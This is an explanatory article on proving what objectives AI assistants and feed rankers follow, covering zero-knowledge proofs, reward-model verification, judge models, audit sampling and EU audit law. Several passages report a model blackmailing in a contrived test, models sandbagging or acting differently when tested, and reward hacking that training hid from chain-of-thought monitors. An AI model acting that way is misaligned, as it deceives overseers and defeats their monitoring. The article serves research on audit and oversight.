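A feed like X's is built around a formula, so the platform can declare much of its objective in a few numbers. An AI assistant has no such formula. It writes its reply one token at a time, and its objective depends on how a company trained it and on the instructions it receives with the user's message.

### Where an assistant's objective sits

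After a model has learned to predict text, its maker usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. If r(x, y) is its score for reply y to prompt x, training typically tries to raise the average of

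r(x, y) − β · (a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point),

where the company chooses β. This is the closest thing an assistant has to a scoring rule, but the company uses it only in training. No program has to compute r when the assistant answers a user.

The company may also publish a prose specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. At run time, a system prompt gives the assistant standing instructions that users normally can't see. Commercial instructions, such as to recommend a sponsor's hotels, could come from that prompt, the product data the assistant looks up, or its training.

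| Part of the objective | What the company can commit to | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The reward model's weights | That this reward model gave a certain score |
| Written specification | The text | That the text was in the prompt or the training data, or that a chosen judge model approved the replies |
| System prompt | The text | That a reply came from this prompt, and that the prompt passes a mechanical test |
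| Commercial instructions | The text or data, if it is part of the model's input | The same as for a system prompt |

### Proving things about a hidden prompt

The system prompt is the easiest of these to handle, because it is simply part of the model's input. In *NanoZK*, the prover can publish a hash of the encoded input and keep the input itself hidden from the auditor. An assistant's user would also want to confirm that their own message was in that input. Let s be the hidden system prompt, u the user's message, and s‖u the two joined together. The company would then prove that

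H(W, r) = c, H(s, q) = e and f(W, s‖u) = y.

The user knows u, the reply y and the commitments c and e, but not the weights W or the prompt s. The random number q stops a rival from confirming a guess about the prompt. *NanoZK* instead relies on the input being hard to guess, but a standard prompt with one advertiser's name added might be easy to guess.

If the company enters e in a transparency log, users can check that they all have the same prompt. But prompts often include the date, the user's location or notes from earlier conversations, so the company would have to commit to a template and declare what may fill each gap. Meta already logs hashes of the hidden system prompts in its WhatsApp service, though it relies on attested hardware rather than proofs.

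Users cannot learn from the commitment what the prompt contains. A trusted reader could inspect the prompt in confidence and confirm that it matches e. A circuit could also check that the prompt contains none of 500 listed company names, but the company could get round this by writing "the chain with the blue logo" instead of a name.

A matched test would be harder to evade. After the company has committed to its model and prompt, the auditor draws 1,000 travel questions. The company runs the model on each question twice, once with the real prompt and once with a neutral prompt that the auditor wrote, and proves how often the model recommends a certain hotel chain under each prompt. If the counts were 310 and 120, the real prompt would clearly favour the chain, and nobody outside the company would have needed to read that prompt. The test would detect this only if the auditor thought to check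 that chain.

These tests would miss a preference trained into the weights, because both runs use the same model. They would also miss one in the data the assistant looks up. If a search tool returns only the sponsor's hotels, even an unbiased model with a neutral prompt will recommend them. The relation therefore has to cover everything the model reads, and the company has to show that the search left nothing out, as with posts missing from a feed.

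Assistants raise a further problem because they usually generate each token partly at random. Suppose 5% of honest replies to a question would mention a sponsor. A company that generated 20 replies and looked for one with a mention would find one 64% of the time, and it could truthfully prove that its model had written that reply. To prevent this, the company can commit to a secret random number before it sees the message, and the user's app can then supply a number of its own. The two numbers together determine every random choice, so only one reply is valid.

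### How large a model the proofs can handle

All of this requires proving that a language model produced a reply, which is still slow. The table lists results for several systems.

| System | What the prover proved | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A run of a model with 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT, timed by Sanjaya and colleagues | A run of GPT-2 on 64 tokens | 192 processor cores, 755 GB of memory | 147.7 s |
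| *NanoZK* | One transformer block of width 128 | One processor, 64 GB of memory | 94.2 s |
| Wang's ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix multiplication from a model with 671 billion weights | One workstation, 64 GB of memory | 204,138 s |

The machine that produced the zkGPT proof needed only 94.55 milliseconds to generate the response, so proving it took about 1,560 times as long. The prover also used 240.5 GB of memory for 64 tokens and 532.4 GB for 256. Sanjaya and colleagues built zkComposer, which splits the proof into parts, to reduce both proving time and memory use. If its best speed-up over zkGPT, a factor of 6.84, applied to this case, the proof would take about 22 seconds. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with current assistants.

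zkPyTorch reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token reply one token at a time would take about 21 hours. A faster way is to prove a single pass over the finished reply. A transformer can make a prediction at every position in that pass, so one proof can check every token.

*NanoZK*'s proving times for GPT-2 are projections. GPT-2 has 12 blocks of width 768, and the test machine ran out of memory on a single complete block of width 256. *NanoZK* projects from smaller tests that proving the whole model would take about 14 minutes if one GPU proves the blocks in turn, or about two minutes with 12 GPUs. Its accuracy results are more solid. Replacing functions such as softmax with 16-bit lookup tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

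ZK-DeepSeek is by far the largest model on the list, but Wang timed only separate components, on an input of 24 tokens. The matrix multiplication in the table took 2.4 days, and one softmax step took 11 hours. A full run needs many such steps in each layer, so the system would have to be several orders of magnitude faster to be practical. Wang expects a GPU version to achieve that speedup.

The part of the proof that deals with the model's weights took about 95% of the time for that matrix multiplication. Wang proposes reusing this part for later requests, which would save a lot of time. But the check depends on a random number, and a prover who already knows that number when computing an output may be able to find a wrong output that passes, so any reuse has to prevent this.

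ZK-DeepSeek's circuit checks the list of numbers for each input token against a public hash. A proof about prompts needs this step because it ties the proof to the actual text.

### VRMaaS: proving a reward model's score

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, so it is easier to prove things about than an assistant. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for companies that sell such scores. In the paper's example, a marketplace pays workers based on a reward model's scores for the replies they submit. A worker with a low score can't tell whether the provider ran a cheaper model or returned the score of someone else's reply.

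VRMaaS works as follows:

1. The provider registers a commitment to the reward model's weights. The verification software and the numerical settings, such as scale factors and lookup tables, get public identifiers.
2. The requester sends a prompt and a reply. The provider hashes together the names of the service and the requester, digests of the two texts, a fresh random number and the policy that applies. The result is the request's identifier.
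3. The provider runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and records every operation in a fixed order.
4. It proves the matrix multiplications and additions with the sum-check protocol, and functions such as softmax with lookup tables. It combines multiplications of the same shape into one check.
5. It proves that the hidden numbers used as weights in these operations are the ones in the registered commitment.
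6. It packages the score, the proof and all the identifiers, and computes a hash that auditors use to identify the package.
7. An auditor checks the whole package without running the model.

The identifiers help prevent the misuse of proofs. To test this, Liao and colleagues built a simpler system, which proves that an output came from running a model but doesn't tie the proof to a particular request or model commitment. The simpler system accepted six kinds of substitution, including a different request identifier, a different model commitment and an old proof presented as new. VRMaaS rejected all six. In a separate test on full-sized models, VRMaaS rejected 13 kinds of attack and accepted the valid package each time.

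The tests used reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, on a machine with 192 processor cores and one A100 GPU. Producing a complete package took between 49.8 seconds (smallest model, 256 tokens) and 206.1 seconds (largest model, 512 tokens). Auditors needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check one. For the largest model, step 5 took three-quarters of the time, so proving the computation itself was fairly quick.

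These are practical speeds for settling a dispute, but several limits matter if the score is meant to be evidence about an assistant's objective:

- The proof covers a rounded copy of the reward model. Liao and colleagues compared it with the original on 200 pairs of replies in each setting. The two preferred the same reply in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, with the worst results on the longest texts. A 6.5% disagreement could noticeably change what a model learns.
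- The proof starts after the software has turned the text into numbers. The request identifier names a prompt and a reply, but the circuit doesn't check that the network read those texts.
- Auditors see some values calculated from the secret weights, though not the weights themselves.
- A valid score can come from a bad reward model. Liao and colleagues state that VRMaaS does not certify that the model is fair, aligned or hard to exploit.

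A company could also obtain a valid proof for every score and then train its assistant on different numbers. To rule this out, it would have to prove that the assistant wrote the replies, that the reward model scored them, and that each training step used those scores. Proving a million scores, at 206 seconds each, would alone take one such machine six and a half years.

### Objectives written in prose

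Companies describe what they want from an assistant mostly in words. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior", but it isn't formal in the mathematical sense that a circuit requires. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organizes it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

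The Spec also contains an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update removed much of the detailed guidance on style. That may well be good for the models, but rules about style were among the easier ones to check by machine, because a circuit can count the words in a reply, while there is no equation it could use to check for care.

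*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI agents that carry out financial transactions. Developers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion weights. As each generation of agents becomes more capable, outsiders can verify less of what the agents do.

When a specification can't be written as an equation, a company can use a judge model, a language model that takes the specification, the prompt and the reply as input and classifies the reply as compliant or not. The judge is an ordinary network, so a prover can commit to its weights and prove that its verdicts came from them. Liao and colleagues note that their packages could be adapted to such verdicts. The proof would show that a certain judge approved 97% of the replies, which supports a claim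 about compliance with the specification only as far as the judge is reliable.

Suppose an assistant breaks the specification in 1% of its replies, and the judge flags 90% of violations and 2% of good replies. In a test of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 good replies, 288 in total. A judge that flags 2.88% of good replies would produce the same total for an assistant that broke no rules. The auditor can't tell these cases apart without knowing the judge's error rates, and measuring those takes people who have read the specification and mostly agree on what it requires.

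That agreement is hardest to reach in the cases that matter most. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If so, a judge could agree with every published example and still be unreliable on the difficult ones. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) find little independent guidance on writing model specs and list eight open problems.

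Faithfulness to intent is also hard to judge because it depends partly on facts that no log contains, so even a perfect reader of the conversation would sometimes have to guess whether a reply served what the user wanted. The judge becomes less useful as evidence if the company trains its assistant to satisfy it, since the assistant may learn to produce replies that the judge rates highly instead of replies that meet the specification. An auditor could choose the judge after the company has committed to its assistant, as with the test text in the zkLLMPoT protocol.

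A specification can also describe a goal that the model hasn't reached. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Reuters, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. OpenAI could prove that the Spec's text was in the training data, but by its own account the models still wouldn't fully reflect it.

### The reward and what the model learned from it

Even a precise training reward doesn't determine which objective the model learns. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for correct answers, and the users in its training conversations often mention what they think the answer is. If those users are always right, an assistant that works out the answer and one that agrees with the user earn the same rewards. A proof of training could be valid for either assistant, and their answers would differ only when a user is wrong.

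The same ambiguity prevents an outsider from inferring a feed's objective from its rankings, but here it affects the company too. The company knows the reward, the data and the weights, and still can't infer the assistant's aim from them.

Experiments at Google DeepMind show that training data can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The model expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the training examples that displayed one of these unwanted traits often failed to remove the trait.

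Another model, the teacher, had written the example replies. For date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts that they could delete, along with the replies, without removing the trait. Having a different teacher answer the same prompts did remove it. They still don't know which features of the data carry the traits. A company could therefore prove that it trained on a dataset filtered to contain no examples of blackmail, and the model might still blackmail someone in a test. The commitment to the data should at least record which model wrote each example.

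Reinforcement learning is no easier to predict. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. According to the paper, work on the subject currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If such measurements become reliable, an auditor could run them as audit functions on a committed training run. For now, testing the finished model gives better evidence of what it learned.

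Tests of an assistant can mislead, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility, along with deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of misuse risks. A proof can guarantee that the tested model is the one deployed, but not that it behaves the same way in testing and deployment.

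### When the developer is wrong about the reward

A company can also be mistaken about the reward itself. Suppose it wants to penalize reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task. If the penalty accidentally also depends on the reasoning the model writes before it answers, the model can reduce the penalty by leaving its hacks out of that reasoning.

Google analysed the effect of training on a model's reasoning, using an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, in a passage of its safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought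 that the model was hacking less. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often in the first run.

Whether a proof of training would expose the supposed company's mistake depends on where the circuit comes from. Let a be the model's answer and t its reasoning. In simplified form, the company means to use one reward and actually uses another:

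intended: score(a) − penalty(a)

actual: score(a) − penalty(a, t)

Engineers usually make a circuit by converting the program they already have, so the circuit would contain the same mistake and every proof would be valid. If they wrote the circuit from the intended rule instead, the proof would fail at the first reply for which the program and the circuit computed different penalties, and the company would discover the mistake almost at once.

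Outsiders might then find the problem by reading the published relation and noticing that t is an input to the penalty. That would be hard, since the company's own engineers would have missed it even with access to the code. VRMaaS might not help either, because its proof starts after the text has been converted to numbers. The request identifier could therefore refer only to the answer while the network scored the answer and the reasoning together.

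Even a proof that exposed the wrong input would not reveal its effect. Google found the effect in its own run by comparing what the model did with what it wrote about its actions throughout training. An outside auditor could do the same if the company committed to saved copies of the model and to the solutions and reasoning each copy produced. The audit function would count the hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, and it would need a way to recognize a hack from the solution alone.

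## What proving would cost at the scale of a feed, and what checking a sample buys

Proving one score or one audit takes a manageable amount of computation. A large feed scores posts around the clock, so the computation needed to prove every score depends on how much each proof takes and how many posts the platform ranks.

### From one post to a day of feeds

In 2024, Chen and colleagues needed 358.7 seconds to prove one score from Twitter's older ranker on a server with 32 virtual processors. Assuming such a server rents for $2 an hour, proving one post's score costs about $0.20. Proving the scores of all 1,500 candidates in a request would cost $299 and occupy the server for six days. Assuming also that a platform answers a billion fresh requests a day, proving them all would cost $299 billion a day.

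The fastest provers since then are for language models. Their speeds can be applied to a ranker by dividing the proving time by the number of weights (learned numbers) and the number of tokens. A language model uses each weight about once per token, and Twitter's ranker used each of its 48.1 million weights about once per post, so a post counts as one token. The 2024 result comes to 7.5 million picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and post.

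In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of a model with 32 billion weights on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one GPU at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is about 0.7 picoseconds per weight per token. Anthropic's FlashProve takes about 0.56 picoseconds by Solberg's figures, and a system from the vendor Attestable takes about 0.6 by the figures in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

The ten-million-fold difference from 2024 exaggerates the progress. The 2024 server had no GPU and proved one post at a time, while the new provers spread their fixed overhead over thousands of tokens. Part of that overhead is opening the commitment to the weights, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found hardly changes between 64 and 2,048 tokens in fine-tuning. A ranker is also much smaller than these language models, so fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the work. A more cautious estimate comes from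 a prover that handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on ordinary server processors, or about 2,800 picoseconds per weight per token.

| Proving speed | Ranker | Cost per request | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Twitter's older ranker | $299 | $299 billion |
| GPT-2 prover on ordinary processors | Twitter's older ranker | $0.11 | $110 million |
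| Solberg, rate on 16,384 tokens (0.75 picoseconds) | Twitter's older ranker | $0.00004 | $40,000 |
| Solberg, rate on 16,384 tokens (0.75 picoseconds) | Transformer with a billion weights | $0.001 | $1 million |

The last row is a guess at something like X's current ranker, whose size X has not published. It assumes the model takes in 500 past actions and the 1,500 posts, with one position for each. Both GPU rows are lower bounds, since nobody has run these provers on a recommender, and a feed needs more precise arithmetic for its rare actions.

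Using a ratio avoids most of these guesses. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model on the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service needs to read a prompt. A platform that ranks its feed on 1,000 GPUs would therefore need roughly 40,000 to 90,000 more GPUs to prove all of its ranking. Few companies would pay for that voluntarily, but the expense is not absurd, as $299 billion a day would be.

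Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and anyone who collected about 19,000 of them could work out the model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At the tested batch size of 24, a billion requests a day would use up a commitment in less than half an hour, even if each request fitted into one 1,024-token window. Each of Solberg's proofs is 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, so checking a billion a day would keep about 220,000 cores busy. A further proof that the checks succeeded would reduce that work, but Solberg has built only parts of such a system.

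The table compares full proofs with attested hardware, using the slowdowns from the earlier tests on language models, and with the present situation.

| | No proof | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof of every feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | Small, with a 1–40% loss of speed | Seconds or more if the viewer waits, none if the proof follows later |
| Computing needed | Ranking only | 1 to 1.7 times the ranking | Roughly 40 to 90 times the ranking, in addition |
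| Who must be trusted | The platform | The chip maker and whoever houses the machines | Nobody for the calculation, if the circuit is correct and the mathematics holds |
| What outsiders learn | The feed | The feed and hashes of the software and weights | The feed, the commitments and usually the model's design |

### How many feeds to check

A platform can prove far fewer feeds and still run a real risk of being caught. Suppose a fraction f of its feeds departs from the declared rule. An auditor picks n feeds at random and demands a full proof of each. The chance that every pick misses is

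(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of feeds are bad, a random sample of n feeds has a 95% chance of including at least one bad feed when n is about 3/f. The costs below use the 2024 figure and the billion-weight estimate.

| Share of feeds that depart from the rule | Checks needed | Cost in 2024 | Cost at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $90,000 | $0.31 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $9 million | $31 |
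| 0.0001% | 3 million | $900 million | $3,100 |

An auditor needs the same number of checks whether the platform serves a million feeds or a billion. In 2024, an auditor could realistically have looked only for widespread cheating. At anything near the newer rate, a large company could easily prove 30,000 feeds. It would probably find it harder to keep the receipts, viewer histories and old models that the proofs refer to.

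If an auditor checks a sample of 300 feeds and finds no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all feeds broke the rule. On a platform that serves a billion feeds a day, nearly ten million a day could still break it.

The platform can also save work within each feed by committing to all 1,500 scores, proving that it sorted them correctly, and proving the model's predictions only for the 35 posts that the viewer saw. At 2024 prices, proving those predictions would cost $7 instead of $299. These proofs would expose a post with an inflated score, because the post has to appear on the screen to benefit the platform. They would miss a post whose score the platform had lowered to keep it off the screen, including a competitor that it pushed down to make room for a favourite. A random check of one unseen post would find a single lowered score only once in 1,465 tries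 on average, so it would be more effective for the post's author to name it for checking.

### One account and a few hundred viewers

Random checks are poor at catching a small, targeted departure from the declared objective. Suppose a platform boosts one politician's posts for 200 political journalists, who each load ten feeds a day. That affects 2,000 feeds out of a billion. An auditor who checked 30,000 random feeds would have a 6% chance of finding an affected one, and would need to check 1.5 million for a 95% chance. The boost could still matter a lot, because journalists decide what other people read about.

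The longer the platform keeps up the boost, the more likely the auditor is to catch it. If the boost lasted a month and the auditor checked 30,000 feeds every day, the chance of detection would rise to 83%. A boost that ran only on the day before an election would give the auditor just one day's sample.

The people affected can choose much better samples. If the platform boosted the politician's posts in every feed a journalist received, one challenge from that journalist would catch it. If it boosted them in one in ten of those feeds, 29 challenges from a few suspicious journalists would give a 95% chance of catching it.

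Most targets, however, would suspect nothing, because a boosted account looks much like a popular one. Apps could therefore challenge one in every thousand feeds at random. In this example, that would require a million proofs a day, cost about $1,000 a day at the newer rate, and give an 86% chance of catching the boost on the first day. Each viewer's app would check a proof about its own feed, so no auditor would need to collect a million people's histories. The platform would have to limit extra challenges to prevent a hostile group from swamping it.

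### Why the platform must commit before the draw

These probabilities assume that the platform fixed its feeds before it knew which ones it would have to prove. Otherwise, it could rank those feeds honestly and the rest however it liked. The signed receipts described earlier fix the feeds. The platform could hash each hour's receipts into a single root and publish it, and a public random number drawn afterwards would select the feeds to prove.

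Deriving the selection from the root itself, as non-interactive proofs do with their "coin tosses", is unsafe for small samples. If 1% of feeds depart from the declared objective and 300 are checked, about one selection in twenty misses every bad feed. As with the order of ZkAudit's training examples, the platform could keep changing one random number until it liked the result, and about twenty quick attempts would probably be enough.

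Removing this advantage takes many more samples. Song's system, which proves randomly chosen parts of a language model's work on each reply, aims to give a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts less than one chance in 2⁴⁰ of escaping detection. To meet that target for a departure in 10% of the work, it needs 691 samples from each of three groups. If the provider could not influence the selection, 29 samples would catch the same departure 95% of the time, so an outside source of randomness is worth some trouble to arrange.

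Auditors also have to count a missing proof as a failed one. If they allowed 1% of proofs to be missing because of technical faults, the platform could claim a fault whenever the sample included a feed it had tampered with.

Song's method of sampling the computation within a single answer is less useful for a feed. The chance of catching a provider is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, where σ is the share of the computation that is wrong and k is the number of samples. Replacing the whole model with one that needs less computation makes σ close to 1, so a few samples expose it. Adding a bonus to one post changes almost none of the computation, so σ is close to 0 and a few samples would probably miss it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply and stay within the rules. Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against small changes to the output. A platform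 that sampled its network's computation this way would still need to prove the weighted sum and the sorting in full, which takes little computation.

### Checking one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and drops the full proof altogether. The provider has already published a commitment to its weights. For each query:

1. The provider runs the model and keeps the output of every artificial neuron, a record called the trace. It commits to the whole trace with a hash tree and sends the commitment along with the answer.
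2. The verifier sends a random number.
3. That number selects one neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each neuron on this path, the provider reveals the weights and all the incoming values, with the hashes that tie them to the two commitments.
5. The verifier recalculates each neuron on the path and compares the result with the trace.

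For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is −7, ReLU makes its output 0, so a trace that lists 1 fails the check.

Checking isolated neurons at random works less well than checking a path. In experiments, two models given the same input often had nearly identical early layers and differed mostly in later ones, so a randomly chosen neuron might fall in an early layer and match even if the models differ. A path passes through every layer and ends at the input, which the provider cannot alter.

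The researchers compared their method with zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge system, on the language model Llama-2-7B:

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Main work for the prover | 388.3 s to make the proof | 5.8 ms to commit to the trace |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.36 s | 12.4 ms |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No, the proof contains some of them |

The prover does about 67,000 times less work because it hashes numbers that the model computes anyway, but the verifier gets a much weaker guarantee than ordinary soundness. The method is meant to catch a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's real trace. In tests with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights are very similar, the traces differed measurably on the paths examined. The tests also included attempts to forge traces, for example by adjusting the inner values until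 they led to a chosen output. None of these attempts on Llama-2 produced a trace close enough to pass, but a cleverer attack might.

A provider that can write anything in the trace has an easier way to raise one post's predicted chance of a like. It can change one neuron in a middle layer and calculate everything after that neuron honestly. Only the check on that neuron would fail. If the layer has N neurons, a single random path includes the false one with a probability of at most about 1/N. With 4,096 neurons, a 95% chance of detection would take more than 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, those would total about 42 GB if none of the data overlapped, and they would reveal a great deal of the model.

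So this method could show with little computation that a platform had swapped out its declared ranker, but it is poorly suited to finding a hidden bonus for certain items. A small enough bonus could also pass as a rounding error, because the check tolerates small differences. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* suggests doing each path check inside a small zero-knowledge proof, which would hide the values that the check otherwise reveals. That should be much faster than proving the whole network, but nobody has built it yet.

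### Proving only when someone objects

Optimistic schemes accept every result by default and do the heavy computation only after a complaint. Some systems built on the Ethereum blockchain already handle transactions this way. For a feed, the platform would rank posts at normal speed and issue receipts. A viewer or author could challenge a receipt, and the platform would then have to produce a full proof by a deadline or lose the dispute.

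If one feed in 100,000 led to a dispute, a platform with a billion requests a day would have to make 10,000 proofs a day. These would cost about $3 million a day at the 2024 price and about $10 at the newer rate.

Settling a dispute can take even less computation if two parties can both run the model. Each commits to a trace of its computation, and a referee searches for the first step on which they disagree. Suppose the computation has eight steps and the parties' final answers differ. The referee compares their records at step 4, which match, then at step 6, which differ, then at step 5, which match. The referee then recalculates only step 6. Each record includes a hash of all the earlier values, so a match at step 5 means that the first five steps agree. A network with a billion steps needs only about 30 comparisons. If at least one party is honest, the referee always accepts the correct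 answer.

A secret ranker doesn't fit this arrangement well, because only the platform has the weights. The platform could give a copy to an independent body to rerun disputed feeds, but it would then have to trust that body with its model. The zero-knowledge proof version avoids this and needs no second party.

Optimistic schemes also need old data. To prove last month's feed, the platform must still have the model, the viewer's history and every candidate post as it stood at the time. Storing 4 MB of model inputs per request would take 4 petabytes a day. Storing only the posts' IDs, at 8 bytes each, would take about 12 terabytes a day, but then the platform must be able to reconstruct the model's inputs for each post, including the post's like count at that moment.

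Honest platforms also face a risk, because most proofs cover a whole-number version of the live model. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-weight model, the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. A ranker with a similar mismatch would often order nearly equal posts differently, so an honest platform would lose disputes. It could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. Song instead checks each sampled block of the original computation against a permitted rounding error, and found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models.

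A small chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If a platform tampers with 0.01% of its feeds and the auditor checks 300, the chance of catching it is 3%. A company that cared only about money would still behave if the fine were more than about 33 times what it stood to gain. That reasoning suits an AI provider tempted to save money by running a cheaper model, but it is less convincing for a feed whose owner wants to help a political ally, because the owner may consider that worth any fine a regulator is likely to impose.

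## What audit law asks for, and the proposals to meet it with proofs

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that misrepresents how its feed ranks content could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the DSA the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The text that the Council of the EU (2022) published doesn't mention zero-knowledge proofs, so the value of a proof depends on which duty it is meant to help meet.

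| Duty | Who receives the information | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27: describe the recommender's main parameters | Everyone | Show that the description is true, but not replace it |
| Articles 34 and 35: assess and reduce risks to society | Regulators, then the public | Show that a safeguard ran, but not that it was enough |
| Article 37: undergo an independent audit every year | The auditor, then regulators and the public | Serve as part of the evidence |
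| Article 40: provide data and explanations | Regulators and approved researchers | Stand in for some data that the platform wants to keep secret |
| Articles 69 and 72: submit to inspection and monitoring | The European Commission | Very little, though commitments would help |

### A public description of the feed

Article 27 requires a platform to explain, in plain language in its terms and conditions, the main parameters of its recommender and any options users have to change them. As worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must explain why users see what they see, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that the platform doesn't have to list every parameter. Search engines are exempt from this rule.

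People have to be able to read the description, so a proof can't replace it. A proof could show that the description is true, but somebody first has to decide what makes a criterion significant. In X's August configuration, a reply had an action weight of 5 and a like 0.5. If the average post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, the like term adds 0.05 to the average score and the reply term adds 0.025. "Replies count for more than likes" would then be true of the action weights but misleading about the scores. An audit function could measure how often the top post changes when the program leaves out one of the terms, and the platform could publish the result with a proof. Users would learn more from this result than from the action weights alone.

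Businesses have a similar right under Article 5 of the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. A platform must disclose the main parameters of its rankings and explain the effect of any payment that can improve a seller's place. It need not publish the algorithm, so a hotel that has fallen to 40th place on a booking site cannot confirm that its rivals' commissions played no part. A proof of the scoring claim would at least rule out an undeclared payment in the formula. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

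### How the yearly audit works

Under Article 37, each very large platform pays an independent firm to audit it at least once a year. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). For a claim about a recommender, the audit has five steps:

1. The platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms.
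2. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and chooses its methods without influence from the platform.
3. It tests the internal controls and analyses the algorithm, for example from technical documents, logs and interviews with engineers.
4. It tests the algorithm itself if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary.
5. It reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion negative.

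The platform then has three months to publish the report, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Step 4 gives the auditor a lot of discretion. The regulation's introductory recitals recommend tests in simulated environments and on live systems, but its binding articles don't require a test of every algorithm. An auditor could approve a platform's account of its feed without having the model score any posts. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that audits based on a developer's own documents invite selective reporting.

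The regulation asks for a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute, and divides the risk of error into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaks the rule. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditing textbooks usually multiply the three. If an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, and will accept a total of 5%, its detection risk can be as high as

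0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 25%.

The auditor needs to check 138 random feeds to stay within that limit for a departure that affects 1% of feeds. An auditor who did not rely on the company's controls would set control risk at 100%, which lowers the limit to 10% and raises the sample to 230. Relying on the controls therefore cuts the sample by 40%, and much of the evidence about those controls comes from the company.

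Commitments and proofs would fit several of the regulation's provisions well:

- The auditor must draw its samples without interference from the platform and take account of personalization and of groups such as minors. If the platform committed to its feeds before a public random draw, it couldn't prepare the chosen ones. A separate draw could cover minors.
- An error in the testing environment counts as a misstatement, just like an error in a document. A proof or an attestation tied to a logged commitment could show that the test environment held the live model.
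- Each audit period must begin where the last one ended, and the report must record a breach that lasted for only part of the period. X changed its action weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026. A log of versions would capture all of those values, while an auditor who examined the system on one day would see only one.

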